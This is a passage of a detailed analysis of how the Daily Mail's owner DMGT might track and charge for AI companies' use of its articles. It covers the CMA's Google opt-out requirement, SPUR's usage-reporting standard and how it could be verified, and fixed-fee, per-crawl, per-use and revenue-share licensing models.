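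The control is a setting in Search Console that covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Sites are included by default. A change usually takes effect within a day or two, though some content takes longer to disappear, according to Google's *Search generative AI control*. Publishers can already apply the control to part of a site by registering a folder separately. Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide it for individual pages.

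Google warns that when a publisher opts its articles out of AI answers, content from other sites will still appear and may be similar. If the Mail opted its celebrity coverage out, someone who searched for "Ed Sheeran wife" could still get an Overview based on other newspapers. The Mail would lose any clicks from links inside the Overview and probably gain few from ordinary search results.

The opt-out is more useful for a story that only the Mail has. If the paper withheld the hospital report, Google would have little to summarise until another outlet rewrote the story. For news that many outlets cover, opting out would work much better if many publishers did it together, but agreeing to do so could break competition law.

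By early December none of the publishers that Digiday quoted had said it was using the opt-out. Chris Dicker of Candr Media said "everyone is holding off" until Google supplied click data, and the Economist did not think it had tested the control. In October Carly Steven, by then the Mail's director of ecommerce and commercial editorial, said it was discussing how to use the controls. Google had just announced new features that could make its AI results more useful to publishers, she said, so the Mail had to ask, "do we really not want to be there?" (Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google's AI visibility push* reports all three comments.)

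Google has given publishers other reasons not to opt out of its AI features. It now puts its Top Stories box of news links inside some AI Overviews, and one search specialist expects sites that opt out to lose their place there. Google hasn't confirmed this, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. Buttle thinks Google is also using Discover, an important source of traffic for publishers, to make opting out harder. Google summarises articles there "really aggressively", he told Digiday, and the same setting controls those summaries and the ones in search.

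Publishers may also have a financial reason not to opt out. Google has reportedly threatened to exclude those that opt out of AI Overviews from its pilot AI deals (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). The CMA's ban on lower rankings wouldn't obviously prevent this, because Google would be withholding payment rather than a place in search. Tobitt also describes an event, with Meredith on the panel, where publishers heard that it would be a "travesty" if none of them used the opt-out.

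Google released the click data worldwide around 1 December, two days before the CMA's deadline. An analyst who checked ten sites found an average click-through rate of 2.7% in AI features and 7.1% in ordinary web search, according to International Business Times Australia's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google says half of the sites that appear daily in AI features get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall. Both could be true, since ten sites are a very small sample and rates vary widely by type of page.

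The data combines AI Overviews and AI Mode, as the CMA allows, and doesn't list individual searches. Dicker also complained that publishers have to export it by hand, up to 1,000 rows at a time, and can't compare it with figures from before the AI features arrived because they have none.

Better data may not change many decisions. Four people told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that even low click-through rates wouldn't persuade them to opt out. This is reasonable if they care mainly about traffic. A low rate means a publisher would lose little by opting out, but it doesn't show that the publisher would gain anything. The gain would have to come from protecting exclusive stories or getting Google to pay.

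Once page-level controls arrive, DMGT could withhold a random half of its new articles from AI Overviews for a few months and compare search visits to the two halves. The difference would show how many visits the Mail loses by leaving Overviews, which it needs to know to decide whether to leave.

### Where a payment rule stands

The CMA said in January in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding on fair terms for publishers. DMG Media called this too slow. The CMA had already considered payment for content in a 2020 market study and in joint advice with the communications regulator Ofcom in 2021. DMG Media feared that the CMA would find in a year that the controls had failed, and only then start designing a payment rule. It asked the CMA to at least do the design work in the meantime.

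The CMA has since become a little more flexible. In June, when it promised further measures if needed, it cited Google's newly announced changes to search as a reason for close monitoring. In a letter to a House of Lords committee on 13 July, its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the CMA was ready to take further measures, including work on payment. By early November it had imposed three requirements on Google, the other two on fair ranking and data portability. It was also considering one on users' choice of search service, but none of these is a payment rule.

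Even if the CMA acts, publishers could wait a long time for payment. The publisher requirement took about four months from consultation to decision, and Google then had six months to comply with most of it. If the CMA proposed a payment rule in June 2027 and followed the same timetable, the rule would take effect around April 2028. The CMA could use the final offer mechanism only after that, and only if Google broke the rule and then disobeyed an order.

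The evidence the CMA plans to use may also be hard to interpret. It will treat deals between Google and publishers as a possible sign that the controls have improved publishers' bargaining position. But if Google does exclude publishers that opt out, those deals could instead mean that Google can keep them in cheaply. Low use of the opt-out could mean either that publishers are content with AI Overviews or that they feel unable to leave. DMGT would strengthen its case for payment by giving the CMA its own test results and a record of any terms Google offers.

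### What regulation adds to a voluntary standard

The CMA has required Google to offer publishers an opt-out, not to penalise them in search for using it, and to supply click data by a fixed date. SPUR could only have requested these measures. Publishers had complained about the missing click data since at least 2025. Google released it two days before the deadline, which suggests the deadline mattered more than the complaints.

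The CMA's power covers only companies it has designated, which in general search means Google, so it doesn't apply to Meta's assistant or OpenAI's fetchers. The CMA must also show that each obligation is proportionate to its aim. It refused to require records of how Google used each article because the aim was to help publishers choose whether to take part, and that choice requires less information than setting a price.

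SPUR doesn't have to meet a legal test before it asks for more detailed data, and its standard can apply to any AI company in any country. It can also revise the standard without a public consultation or the risk of a court challenge. But Google can ignore the standard, and refusing Google would hurt a newspaper more than refusing any other company.

The two approaches could still support each other. The CMA has said it will consider changing the part of the requirement that deals with pages and folders if the industry adopts a different standard for controls. Publishers and AI companies could therefore develop a common control voluntarily, and the CMA could later make it binding on Google.

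## Obtaining usage reports from AI companies and checking them

The CMA declined to make Google tell publishers when and why it used each of their articles. SPUR's Content Telemetry Standard is a common format that any AI company could use to send such records to any publisher. (Telemetry is data a system automatically sends about its own activity.) SPUR published a draft on 12 June 2026 and the first full version in early October. DMGT still has to persuade AI companies to send the records and then check whether they are accurate.

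### What a server log misses

The Mail's log records a visit but not what happens to the text afterwards. AI systems rely heavily on caches, which are stored copies of pages they have already fetched, so they can use an article again without another visit. Langer points out that a system could use an article a thousand times from one stored copy, and the publisher's log would show only a single visit from months earlier.

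Some AI developers get articles from third-party suppliers and never visit the publisher's site. Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, said in Digiday's *SPUR publishes AI content tracking standard* that companies can easily get free credits from services such as Exa and Parallel, which supply web content to AI systems. This gives them the articles immediately, while licensing them properly takes far longer. The Mail's log might show the supplier's crawler, but it wouldn't show which developers received the text.

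### The five events

SPUR's standard divides the use of an article into five events, as Tobitt explained in *SPUR publishes 'common language' for tracking AI use of publisher content* (2026):

- Retrieved: the AI system obtains the article.
- Grounded: the system adds the text to the model's input.
- Cited: the answer refers explicitly to the article.
- Displayed: the user sees the content, through a reference or embedded in the answer.
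- Engaged: the user clicks, copies or shares the content, or tells an AI agent to act on it.

Springer also directs OpenAttribution, a non-profit standards body whose earlier specification uses the same five events. OpenAttribution's *Know when AI uses your content* explains why grounding should be counted separately. A system might fetch 30 articles for a question and load only three into the model's input, so a count of fetches would include 27 articles that it never used. OpenAttribution overstates the case when it says grounding captures what influenced the response, because a model can ignore text in its input. But an article that the system never loaded can't have contributed through grounding.

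The definitions still don't fully settle what counts as a display. OpenAttribution's *Glossary* describes display as showing the content in a card, sidebar or similar place, which is narrower than Tobitt's description. If a visible link counts, nearly every citation will also be a display. DMGT would need to settle this in a contract before it accepted payment per display.

The October version kept the five events. Springer said one of the main changes from the June draft was the addition of media other than text, which matters to a publisher with as many photographs and videos as the Mail. The new version also works more easily with C2PA, a standard for attaching signed records of origin to media files. The Independent Media Association reported in August that feedback on the draft had already led to stronger privacy protections and more vendor-neutral reporting.

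### One article in a thousand answers

In an invented example, an assistant fetches the hospital report from the Mail's website once, stores it and uses it to answer questions from 1,000 people. It cites the Mail in 200 of the answers, 150 people see an excerpt, and five click through to the article.

| Event | Number | What the Mail's log records | What a usage report adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 1 fetch from the site | One visit | The AI company's own record of the fetch |
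| Grounded | 1,000 | Nothing | How many answers had the article as input |
| Cited | 200 | Nothing | How many answers credited it |
| Displayed | 150 | Nothing | How many people saw an excerpt |
| Engaged | 5 clicks | Five visits, perhaps without their source | That the visits came from the assistant |

The reports would show the Mail that it gained five readers from 1,000 answers, 800 of which gave it no credit. From its log alone, the Mail would see only five readers for one fetch, which might seem a favourable exchange. The reports would also show that the click rate depends on the denominator, at 3.3% of displays, 2.5% of citations and 0.5% of answers.

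The number of retrievals is less clear than it looks in the table. According to Langer, SPUR's retrieval event also covers reading a cached copy, so the company might report 1,000 retrievals, but only one would appear in the Mail's log. In OpenAttribution's version, a cached article instead produces a new grounding event in each session (roughly, each conversation) that it influences. The grounding count is 1,000 in both versions, so it is the safer basis for comparing AI companies. But if someone asked three questions in one conversation, OpenAttribution's version might count one grounding where a publisher would count three answers.

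### Requiring reports in a licence

A publisher can make reporting a condition of a licence, for example one in the RSL format. The licence refers to SPUR's profile, a set of rules for applying the standard, and states the least that the AI company must report. In the June version of the profile, the central lines for a demanding licence would look like this:

```
"conformance_level": "attribution",
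"privacy_level": "minimal"
```

The *Glossary* defines three conformance levels. At the retrieval level, a company reports only that it obtained an article. At the grounding level, it also reports the articles it loaded into the model's input, and at the attribution level it adds citations and what users did next. In the invented example, if the licence required only retrieval-level reports, the Mail would learn little more than it could from its own log. With grounding-level reports, it would learn about the 1,000 answers but not that 800 of them left out its name.

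DMGT would have to choose the level carefully, because SPUR's profile has a single grade, "Compliant", which a company can earn at any level. An AI company could report only fetches and still call itself compliant, though it would have to send a separate record of each event as it happened, to a destination the publisher chose.

The privacy level sets the least detail a record must contain. At "minimal", the publisher learns only which content the system used. Higher levels add the general type of request, then a summary of the exchange, and finally the full text of the prompt and answer. DMGT could learn a lot from readers' questions, but they could also reveal private information, since someone asking about failings at a hospital may be a patient there. Demanding the full text would also give AI companies a good reason to refuse the whole arrangement.

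A single AI answer may draw on articles from several publishers. SPUR therefore expects the AI company's records to pass through an intermediary that shows each publisher only the events involving its own articles.

### How far the events meet DMGT's requests

The five events would supply about half of the usage data that DMG Media asked the CMA to require from Google.

| DMG Media's request | Whether the five events supply it |
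|---|---|
| Use by purpose: training, fine-tuning or grounding | Grounding only |
| Use by product, such as AI Overviews or the Gemini app | Only if the company identifies each product separately |
| Use by web address, with dates and times | Yes |
| The crawler or other source that supplied the copy | Not reliably |
| Grounding without attribution | Yes, if the company reports both groundings and citations |

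The standard would help most with the last of these. DMG Media said publishers can't tell when Google has used their content without crediting them, so they can't judge whether it is meeting the CMA's attribution rule. The CMA asks Google for click data in its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, but that data doesn't reveal uncredited uses.

Reporting usage by product depends on how AI companies identify their products. In OpenAttribution's *Specifications*, each event includes an identifier for the AI agent. If Google used one identifier for both AI Overviews and AI Mode, publishers would still get combined figures for the two. A licence could require a separate identifier for each product.

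The events also include little information about where a copy came from. OpenAttribution's records show which party observed a retrieval, such as the publisher's server, a content delivery network, a licensed marketplace or the AI agent. If the agent got the hospital report from a scraping service, the agent's record could give the Mail's web address and omit the service. DMG Media wanted to know where copies came from partly so that it could find illegal sources.

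The biggest gap is that none of SPUR's five events happens during training or fine-tuning, even though SPUR says publishers need common standards for training, fine-tuning and grounding. A company could fetch the hospital report, train on it and report only a retrieval. OpenAttribution has a separate standard that lets AI agents declare where their training data came from, but the declaration is optional.

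SPUR could presumably add an event that records when an article enters a training set. This matters to DMGT because DMG Media told the CMA that fine-tuning is a distinct use that should require compensation. Under the present standard, DMGT could negotiate a fee for fine-tuning but would need another way to find out how much had taken place.

### Why a signed report can still be wrong

DMG Media also told the CMA that depending on Google for usage data would be "obviously inappropriate" in licensing negotiations. SPUR's standard has the same weakness, because the AI company that might owe money also writes the usage reports.

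Retrieval is the exception, because the publisher's server or its content delivery network can record the same fetch that the AI company reports. In OpenAttribution's version, the AI system can send a unique identifier with its request. The server records the identifier, and the publisher can use it to match the server's record to the AI company's report. This doesn't help when the AI system uses a cached copy or one from a supplier, because neither involves the publisher's server.

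According to Langer, SPUR's draft acknowledges that no independent party observes the other four events. A publisher can probably check clicks roughly, because they bring visitors to its site. OpenAttribution lets an AI company add a token to each outgoing link so the publisher can match a visit to the answer it came from, but the company creates that token. The publisher has no similar trace of a grounding, citation or display.

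If the assistant's owner reported 600 groundings of the hospital report instead of 1,000, the Mail's log would still show one fetch and five clicks, so the Mail could not use it to detect the undercount.

A cryptographic signature wouldn't reveal the missing 400 either. The AI company signs each record with a private key that only it holds. The publisher checks the signature with a matching public key, which confirms that the company sent the record and that nobody has altered it since. This also makes it hard for the company to deny later what it sent. But the company can still sign a false record or leave one out.

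In *Telemetry*, an opinion article in The Media Leader, Springer promises an "irrefutable ledger" of AI use. He compares telemetry to ads.txt, a system introduced in 2017 in which publishers list the companies authorised to sell their advertising space. The comparison is weak because an advertiser can check a seller against the list on the publisher's website, but nobody outside an AI company has a list of the articles it used for grounding.

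### The evidence profile and seeded markers

Springer has also said that a self-reported record is "only as strong as its weakest incentive". FuzeBox AI (2026), a company that helps businesses use AI and verify the results, published the remark in a September press release announcing a SPUR committee. The committee will draft an evidence profile, an optional addition to the standard that would give publishers ways to check usage reports.

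FuzeBox AI had proposed its own method on 10 July, in which a publisher would put detectable markers in its content, look for them in AI answers and record the results in a ledger that others could audit. Three other organisations filed related proposals within 48 hours, and SPUR made all four co-authors of the profile. Encypher's proposal also dealt with verification, LicenseFoundry's with portable proof that a licence covers the content, and ProRata's with how much the content is used.

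DMGT's investment in ProRata is more of a concern now that ProRata is helping to write SPUR's rules of evidence. The magnitude of use also seems close to what ProRata's own technology estimates. If DMGT has kept its stake, it should stay out of board decisions on ProRata's proposal, even though the profile is optional and companies that build such tools may well understand the problem best.

A marker could be an unusual phrase, a pattern of word choices or a sequence of invisible characters. Mapmakers have sometimes added streets that don't exist to catch copyists, but a newspaper can't plant false facts in a news story about a hospital. It has to put the marker in the wording or formatting, which a model changes when it paraphrases.

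If a sufficiently unusual marker appears in an answer, it is good evidence that text from the marked copy reached the AI system somehow. If the company had reported no use of the article, the publisher would have grounds to challenge that report. Giving each crawler a different marker might also let the publisher identify which crawler took the copy. Paul Wright, FuzeBox AI's general manager, calls a detected marker "independent proof, no cooperation required". That is a fair description of the evidence for copying, but the marker doesn't show how often the system used the article or whether the text came from training or grounding. The system could also have found the passage on another site that had quoted it.

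Failing to find a marker proves much less. The company may have stripped out the invisible characters, the model may have paraphrased, or the answer may have drawn on a different paragraph. If 5% of the answers based on an article reproduce its marker and the Mail checks 20 such answers, the chance of finding no marker is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. With 100 answers, it drops to 0.6%. But if the company removes the marker before the model processes the text, the Mail won't find it however many answers it checks.

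The Mail's staff could also look for missing reports by asking an assistant 100 questions about obscure archive articles that hardly anyone else would ask about that day. If all 100 answers cited the Mail but the AI company reported only 60 matching groundings, it would be failing to report about 40% of such uses, give or take ten percentage points. The test is limited because staff can be sure an answer used the Mail only when it credits the Mail or contains a marker. A company that wanted to hide some of its use could leave uncredited answers out of its reports.

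SPUR's committee was due to hold its first meeting on 15 October to work on "auditing and evidencing". FuzeBox AI says publishers and AI companies can already use the four optional levels in its proposal, but SPUR does not appear to have ratified any of them.

### Buttle's answer: audits and intermediaries

Buttle accepts that the reports depend largely on trust. He told Langer that publishers should negotiate audit rights in their licences and let intermediaries between publishers and AI companies do the checking. He expects the market to develop so that accurate data benefits both sides, and cites online advertising, where fraud was rampant until verification became routine. But he doesn't claim that this will happen by itself, and SPUR has not specified how to enforce the standard.

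Audit rights are the strongest part of his answer. An auditor with access to the AI company's internal records could take a random sample of answers, see which articles the system had loaded for each, and check that the publisher had received the matching reports. None of the outside tests can do this for uncredited answers. But the auditor would have to see records of private conversations, so the licence would need strict limits on what the auditor could pass to the publisher. Audit rights also come with a licence, so they don't cover companies that use articles without one.

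Intermediaries can confirm only what passes through their own systems. If an AI company buys the hospital report once through a marketplace and stores it, the marketplace records one sale however often the company uses the copy, just as the Mail's server recorded one fetch. DMGT could reduce this problem by limiting how long a licensee may keep a copy. If the limit were one day, the company would have to return for a popular article every day, and the intermediary would at least know how long the demand lasted.

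The comparison with advertising is only partly encouraging. Advertisers could refuse to spend money where they couldn't verify the results, but publishers are sellers, and their threat to withhold content is weaker if an AI company can get it elsewhere. Until someone can verify the reports, Langer regards them as a guide to trends but not a basis for billing.

### Which companies have agreed to report

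TollBit and the two other intermediaries that plan to adopt the standard can report only on the content they handle. SPUR also needs reports from the AI developers, because grounding happens inside their systems. When it released the standard in October, it invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join a new AI Licensing Advisory Board, which is meant to make the rules workable for both sides. Springer expected the board to have about 20 members and to meet for the first time that month.

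A Google spokesperson did not say whether the company had accepted, telling Digiday only that it frequently engages with SPUR and other associations. The other four companies did not reply before publication. Pilot projects with technology and AI companies are due to follow, but Springer would not name the participants. SPUR is also building software to make the standard easier for AI companies to adopt, according to Press Gazette.

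Springer says AI companies have a commercial reason to take part, because publishers are moving towards blocking AI systems by default and might keep their sites open if they got data back. He also thinks SPUR influenced the usage reports that Microsoft and Google have begun to provide, but the dates are little evidence for this. Microsoft launched its reports on 10 February, before SPUR launched. Google announced its reports on 3 June, the day the CMA imposed its publisher rule and nine days before SPUR published its draft. SPUR may have influenced later additions to the reports.

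Microsoft provides its reports through Bing Webmaster Tools, its free service for site owners. They show which of a site's pages Microsoft's AI products cite and the "grounding queries", or key phrases, that the AI used to find the cited content (Microsoft, *The AI Performance dashboard*). Since March, site owners have been able to match these queries to individual pages, according to PPC Land's *Bing's AI search tool now maps which pages fuel your brand's citations* (2026). SPUR's standard would not give publishers this information at the minimal privacy level. But the queries relate only to cited content, so if Microsoft's assistant had used the hospital report, the Mail could learn about the 200 answers that credited it but not the other 800.

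DMG Media pointed to Microsoft's reporting as proof that an AI company can separate its products. The proof is weak because, according to Practical Ecommerce's *Bing's Improved AI Performance Section*, Microsoft's dashboard combines data from Copilot, Bing's AI summaries and some unnamed partners, and users can't filter it by source.

Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports that count impressions in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* (2026) noted that the reports reached many more sites in August but still had no data on clicks or queries. Google added clicks in December, which brings the reports closer to SPUR's last two events, but the reports still don't cover grounding.

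Neither Microsoft's nor Google's dashboard would meet SPUR's profile, which requires a real-time record of each event. A publisher can't simply add Microsoft's citations to Google's impressions, because they measure different things.

Practical Ecommerce reports that OpenAI shares ChatGPT figures only with publishers that have licensed their content to it. DMGT has no known licence with OpenAI, so it would have to agree a price without the data it needs to set one.

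## Turning usage into payment

A publisher can sell a licence for a fixed fee without any usage data, but all other ways of charging depend on counting something. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a guide from Prebid, whose open-source software runs advertising auctions on publishers' pages. The guide sorts payments into four models by who pays and what triggers the charge.

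| Model | What someone must measure | Who bears the risk | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Nothing until renewal | The publisher if use is heavy, the AI company if it is light | Neither side knows what the content is worth |
| Price per fetch | Each crawler visit | Mostly the publisher | One paid copy can supply thousands of answers |
| Price per use | Each answer that used an article | Mostly the publisher | The AI company counts the uses and may define them narrowly |
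| Revenue share | The product's revenue and each publisher's contribution | Both, but the publisher may have no guaranteed income | The product earns too little to share |

### Fixed fees

The largest known sums are fixed fees. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, the London Times and the Sun, has a deal with OpenAI worth more than $250m over five years. Meta will pay it up to $50m a year for at least three years, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. Meta can use current articles in its AI products and the archives for training. OpenAI's recent deals with India's two largest newspaper groups are much smaller and could be worth about $5m a year to the publisher of the Times of India and $3m to the Indian Express Group, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026).

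The prices of other recent deals are mostly secret. Reach has signed a two-year deal that gives Google wider rights to its British and Irish content, which Google can use to test AI features, according to Digiday's *Reach CEO touts Google AI deal as a template*. Reach's chief executive, Piers North, also named Amazon among the AI companies Reach already works with, but gave no terms. In Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, two people said the magazine publisher's departing chief executive had told staff about a multi-year agreement. Anthropic paid the Associated Press in early November, its first payment to a news publisher, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*.

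A fixed fee gives a publisher predictable income but may be too low. Jon Roberts of People Inc. calls his company's agreement with Meta an "all-you-can-eat" deal, meaning Meta pays the same however many articles it uses. North said it was hard to negotiate when neither side was sure of the value. He expects data from the Google deal to show at renewal whether Reach can ask for more. A short first contract makes sense because it lets a publisher use such data to renegotiate sooner.

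News Corp's AI deals, worth about $100m a year in total if Meta pays the maximum, give a rough idea of what DMGT might ask for. News Corp's Dow Jones division had quarterly revenue of $644m, according to MarketBeat's *News Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*, and its News Media division had $540m in the following quarter. At that rate the two divisions take in about $4.7bn a year, so the AI deals equal about 2% of their revenue. The same share of DMGT's £600m consumer media revenue would be about £13m. DMGT might well get less, because Dow Jones sells specialist business news that is harder to replace than much of the Mail's output.

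DMGT has some experience of fixed fees from Google. Digiday's *A guide to Google’s AI licensing programs for publishers* lists the Daily Mail among past or present participants in Google News Showcase. Showcase pays publishers monthly to choose and supply articles for panels in Google News and Discover. The fee covers that work and wider access to content, but doesn't explicitly cover use in AI products.

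### Charging for each fetch

Under Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, a publisher sets a price of at least $0.001 for each page a crawler fetches. Cloudflare bills the AI company, keeps an undisclosed share and pays the publisher the rest. The publisher can check every charge against its own server log, so it doesn't have to trust a report from the AI company.

But one payment covers every later use of a stored copy. If the Mail charged $0.001 for the hospital report, it would earn a tenth of a cent in total from the 1,000 answers in the earlier example.

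Conroy writes in *Making AI search smarter* that Cloudflare's data suggests more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Charging per fetch gives AI companies a reason to avoid these visits, and Cloudflare is testing signals that would show crawlers when a page has changed. If the signals work, a publisher that charges per fetch could lose half its income from those charges while AI systems use its articles as much as before.

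### Charging for each use

Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value". In July 2026 Cloudflare began moving towards payment based on use instead. Its first partners were the AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com. Microsoft's content marketplace also charges by use.

The companies don't agree on what counts as a use. Ceramic pays when an article appears in its search results. Google's AI Contribution Pilot pays when Google decides that an article "meaningfully contributed" to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. The definition can affect a publisher's income more than the price per use does. At 0.1p per use, the Mail would earn £1 from the hospital report if it were paid for the 1,000 groundings, 20p if it were paid for the 200 citations and 15p if it were paid for the 150 displays.

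A study by AirOps, a company that analyses AI search, found that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves appear in its final answers. But Pachal (2026) argues in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that uncited pages can still shape an answer, and that a search index is worth more when it includes pages nobody needs today. He has a point, especially about companies that sell access to an index. A publisher could charge these companies a small fee for holding its archive and a further fee for each use.

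Google's pilot shows how little a price per use can bring in. Google hasn't disclosed how it calculates payments. According to Digiday, The Information found that payments ranged from less than $1,000 over several months to more than $1m a year. For several small and mid-sized publishers, the payments came to less than a tenth of 1% of advertising revenue. The same share of DMGT's £148.3m in digital advertising would be under £150,000 a year. The pilot is at an early stage and Google designed it for smaller publishers, so DMGT would more likely negotiate a separate deal, as Reach did.

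### What a scrape would have to cost

DMGT hasn't published a count of how often AI systems scrape its websites. Suppose they do so 200 million times a year, which is somewhat below the rate Reach reported for its own sites. To replace the £26m that DMGT lost in digital advertising in a year, each scrape would have to earn:

£26m ÷ 200m = 13p

Cloudflare's minimum price of $0.001 is about 0.08p, at $1.30 to the pound. The required price is about 170 times that. At the minimum, 200 million scrapes would bring DMGT about £154,000 before Cloudflare took its share.

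DMGT could charge more, since Cloudflare's figure is a minimum. TollBit also lets each site set its own price, so it has no single price to compare. But the content supplier Exa charges AI developers $1 for 1,000 pages of full text, or $0.001 a page, the same as Cloudflare's minimum. A developer that can get the Mail's articles from Exa has little reason to pay the Mail 13p for each.

AI caused only part of the £26m fall. If it accounted for a fifth, DMGT would need 2.6p a scrape, still about 34 times Cloudflare's minimum. AI companies would also scrape less if they had to pay, which would raise the required price.

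Charging for each use could make the price look more reasonable. If AI systems used each scraped copy in 1,000 answers, DMGT would need to charge only 0.013p per answer. But if they used only 15% of the copies, once each, it would need to charge 87p per answer.

North rejects this approach to pricing, telling Digiday that a publisher can't say "I've lost a pound here and I want a pound over back there". He is right that AI companies won't base their offers on what publishers have lost. The 13p is useful mainly for showing how far current crawl prices fall short of replacing the Mail's advertising revenue.

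### ProRata and the revenue-share model

DMGT invested in ProRata in 2024. At the time, ProRata planned to sell subscriptions to an AI answer service and give publishers half the revenue, Press Gazette reported. DMG Media's vice chairman, Rich Caccappolo, said ProRata's technology could become the basis of a sustainable economic model for news.

ProRata works out which sources deserve credit after the system has written an answer. Its founder, Bill Gross, told Caltech's alumni site that a language model breaks the answer into claims and insights. The system looks for these in the original articles and calculates each source's share. ProRata keeps half the revenue and divides the other half among the sources according to those shares.

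Suppose an answer about the hospital contains ten claims of equal weight and earns 2p from advertising. If the system credits six claims to the Mail and four to other publishers, ProRata keeps 1p, the Mail gets 0.6p and the others share 0.4p.

Finding a claim in an article doesn't show where the claim came from. If the Mail broke the hospital story and five other newspapers rewrote it, the same facts would appear in all six. A system that divided the credit equally would pay the Mail a sixth of the money for a story that took several weeks' work. ProRata could give more credit to the first report, but it would then have to establish which report was first and how much the later ones added. Its method also covers only answers, so publishers would need a separate way to charge for training.

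ProRata pays nothing in advance, so a publisher gets nothing if the product doesn't earn money. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Prorata* that by July 2025 the company had switched its revenue plan from subscriptions to advertising. DMG Media was then testing the adverts on its own sites.

In June 2026 ProRata's Gist business announced that DMGT would add two Gist products to Metro first and then to other titles. One, the Question Bar, suggests questions on an article page and answers them from the publisher's content. Advertisers can sponsor the questions, according to Gist (2026). An "Ask Metro" box now appears among the live examples on Gist's website.

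This differs considerably from what DMG Media invested in. The advertising money now comes partly from Metro's own readers using Metro's articles. That might help Metro keep readers on its site, but it doesn't make OpenAI or Google pay. ProRata has also started helping brands appear in other companies' AI answers. It still shares revenue with publishers that license content to it, according to a July announcement by its partner Newstex.

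Neither ProRata nor DMGT appears to have published what DMGT has earned from the arrangement. In June Gist expected to serve over a billion questions a month by the end of September, but this figure may include questions that readers saw and never tapped. If each question earned 1p, which seems generous, a billion a month would bring in £120m a year, and publishers would share £60m of that. If DMGT's articles supplied 5% of the content, it would receive £3m a year.

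DMGT probably still owns part of ProRata. ProRata's announcement of a $40m funding round in September 2025 listed "dmg media" among its backers, and neither side appears to have announced a sale since. The new funding may have reduced DMGT's percentage stake. The shares could become valuable if ProRata does well selling tools to brands, even if it never pays publishers much for their journalism.

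#### Larger shares and larger revenues

A publisher's share matters less than the revenue it applies to. Perplexity promised publishers 80% of revenue from Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025). That is a larger share than ProRata's half, but a million subscribers would produce only $48m a year for all participating publishers together, less than News Corp can earn from Meta alone.

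Yahoo is trying a collective version. In November 2026 it became the first company to take a licence from the RSL Collective, which is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective. Yahoo pays a single fee, which depends on revenue, to use members' content in its AI search engine, Scout. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that the collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, wouldn't disclose the amount. He said the percentage rises as revenue grows, so that new companies can afford to join. A publisher would therefore earn little from a new AI product at first, but more if the product became popular.

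The analytics firm Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. It based the estimate on the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic and on a model of how training data improves AI systems. No large AI developer is known to have agreed to such a rate.

### What publishers' accounts show

AI licensing has begun to make a visible difference to some publishers' results. At USA Today Co., digital revenue outside advertising and subscriptions grew by 125.6% to $33.75m in the first quarter of 2026, Digiday reported. This category includes AI deals, but also syndication and commission from product links. The increase of about $19m outweighed a fall of about $2.5m in digital advertising revenue, which dropped by 3% to $80.9m. The company warned that AI revenue would be "lumpy" and said the first quarter had been particularly strong.

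Reuters took in about $19m from one-off AI licences in the third quarter, according to Digiday. Its organic revenue grew by 12%, or 7% excluding such licences from both years. It expected roughly no growth in the fourth quarter, partly because it had earned $5m from similar licences a year earlier.

At People Inc., licensing revenue rose by 49% in the third quarter while digital advertising fell by 8%, and total digital revenue grew by 2%. Most of the licensing growth came from Apple News and other non-AI sources. At News Corp, revenue in the News Media division, which includes the Sun and the New York Post, fell by 1% in the same quarter, even though Meta had started paying the company.

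Analysts doubt that licensing can make up for lost traffic. In May, Daniel Kurnos of the investment bank Benchmark said there was not yet enough evidence to tell whether licensing would work out as publishers hoped. Matt Prohaska, a consultant, thinks AI deals help publishers for one to eight quarters, but often lose them some of their audience. The benefit may last longer than he expects, since News Corp's OpenAI contract runs for five years. But a new deal raises a publisher's revenue growth only in the first year, while traffic can keep falling every year.

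USA Today Co. easily replaced its lost advertising revenue because it had lost so little. News Corp's deals suggest DMGT could earn £13m, which would cover half of one year's fall in its advertising revenue. DMGT would need more income if advertising fell again.

### What could make AI companies pay

An AI company will pay for a newspaper's articles if taking them without permission becomes too costly, or if it needs something it can't get elsewhere. A court ruling that grounding requires a licence would raise the cost of taking them, as would a payment rule from the CMA, though only for Google. Australia has proposed a 2.25% charge on large technology platforms that don't make deals with news publishers. A platform with A$1bn of revenue subject to the charge would save money by signing qualifying deals that cost less than A$22.5m in total.

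These measures have limits because copyright protects a newspaper's wording much better than the facts it reports. Even after a favourable ruling, an assistant could tell people about the hospital using another newspaper's licensed account.

Blocking crawlers has brought some AI companies into talks with publishers. People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, said that since his company began blocking them it had held productive talks with all kinds of AI companies, but not with Google. In Digiday's *People Inc.’s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom*, Roberts treats the requests that People Inc. blocks as evidence of demand. But they show demand only for free content, and many of the scrapers would presumably go elsewhere if they had to pay. Roberts himself said in March that there was a boom in companies offering to sell publishers' content, but "not yet a boom in the money".

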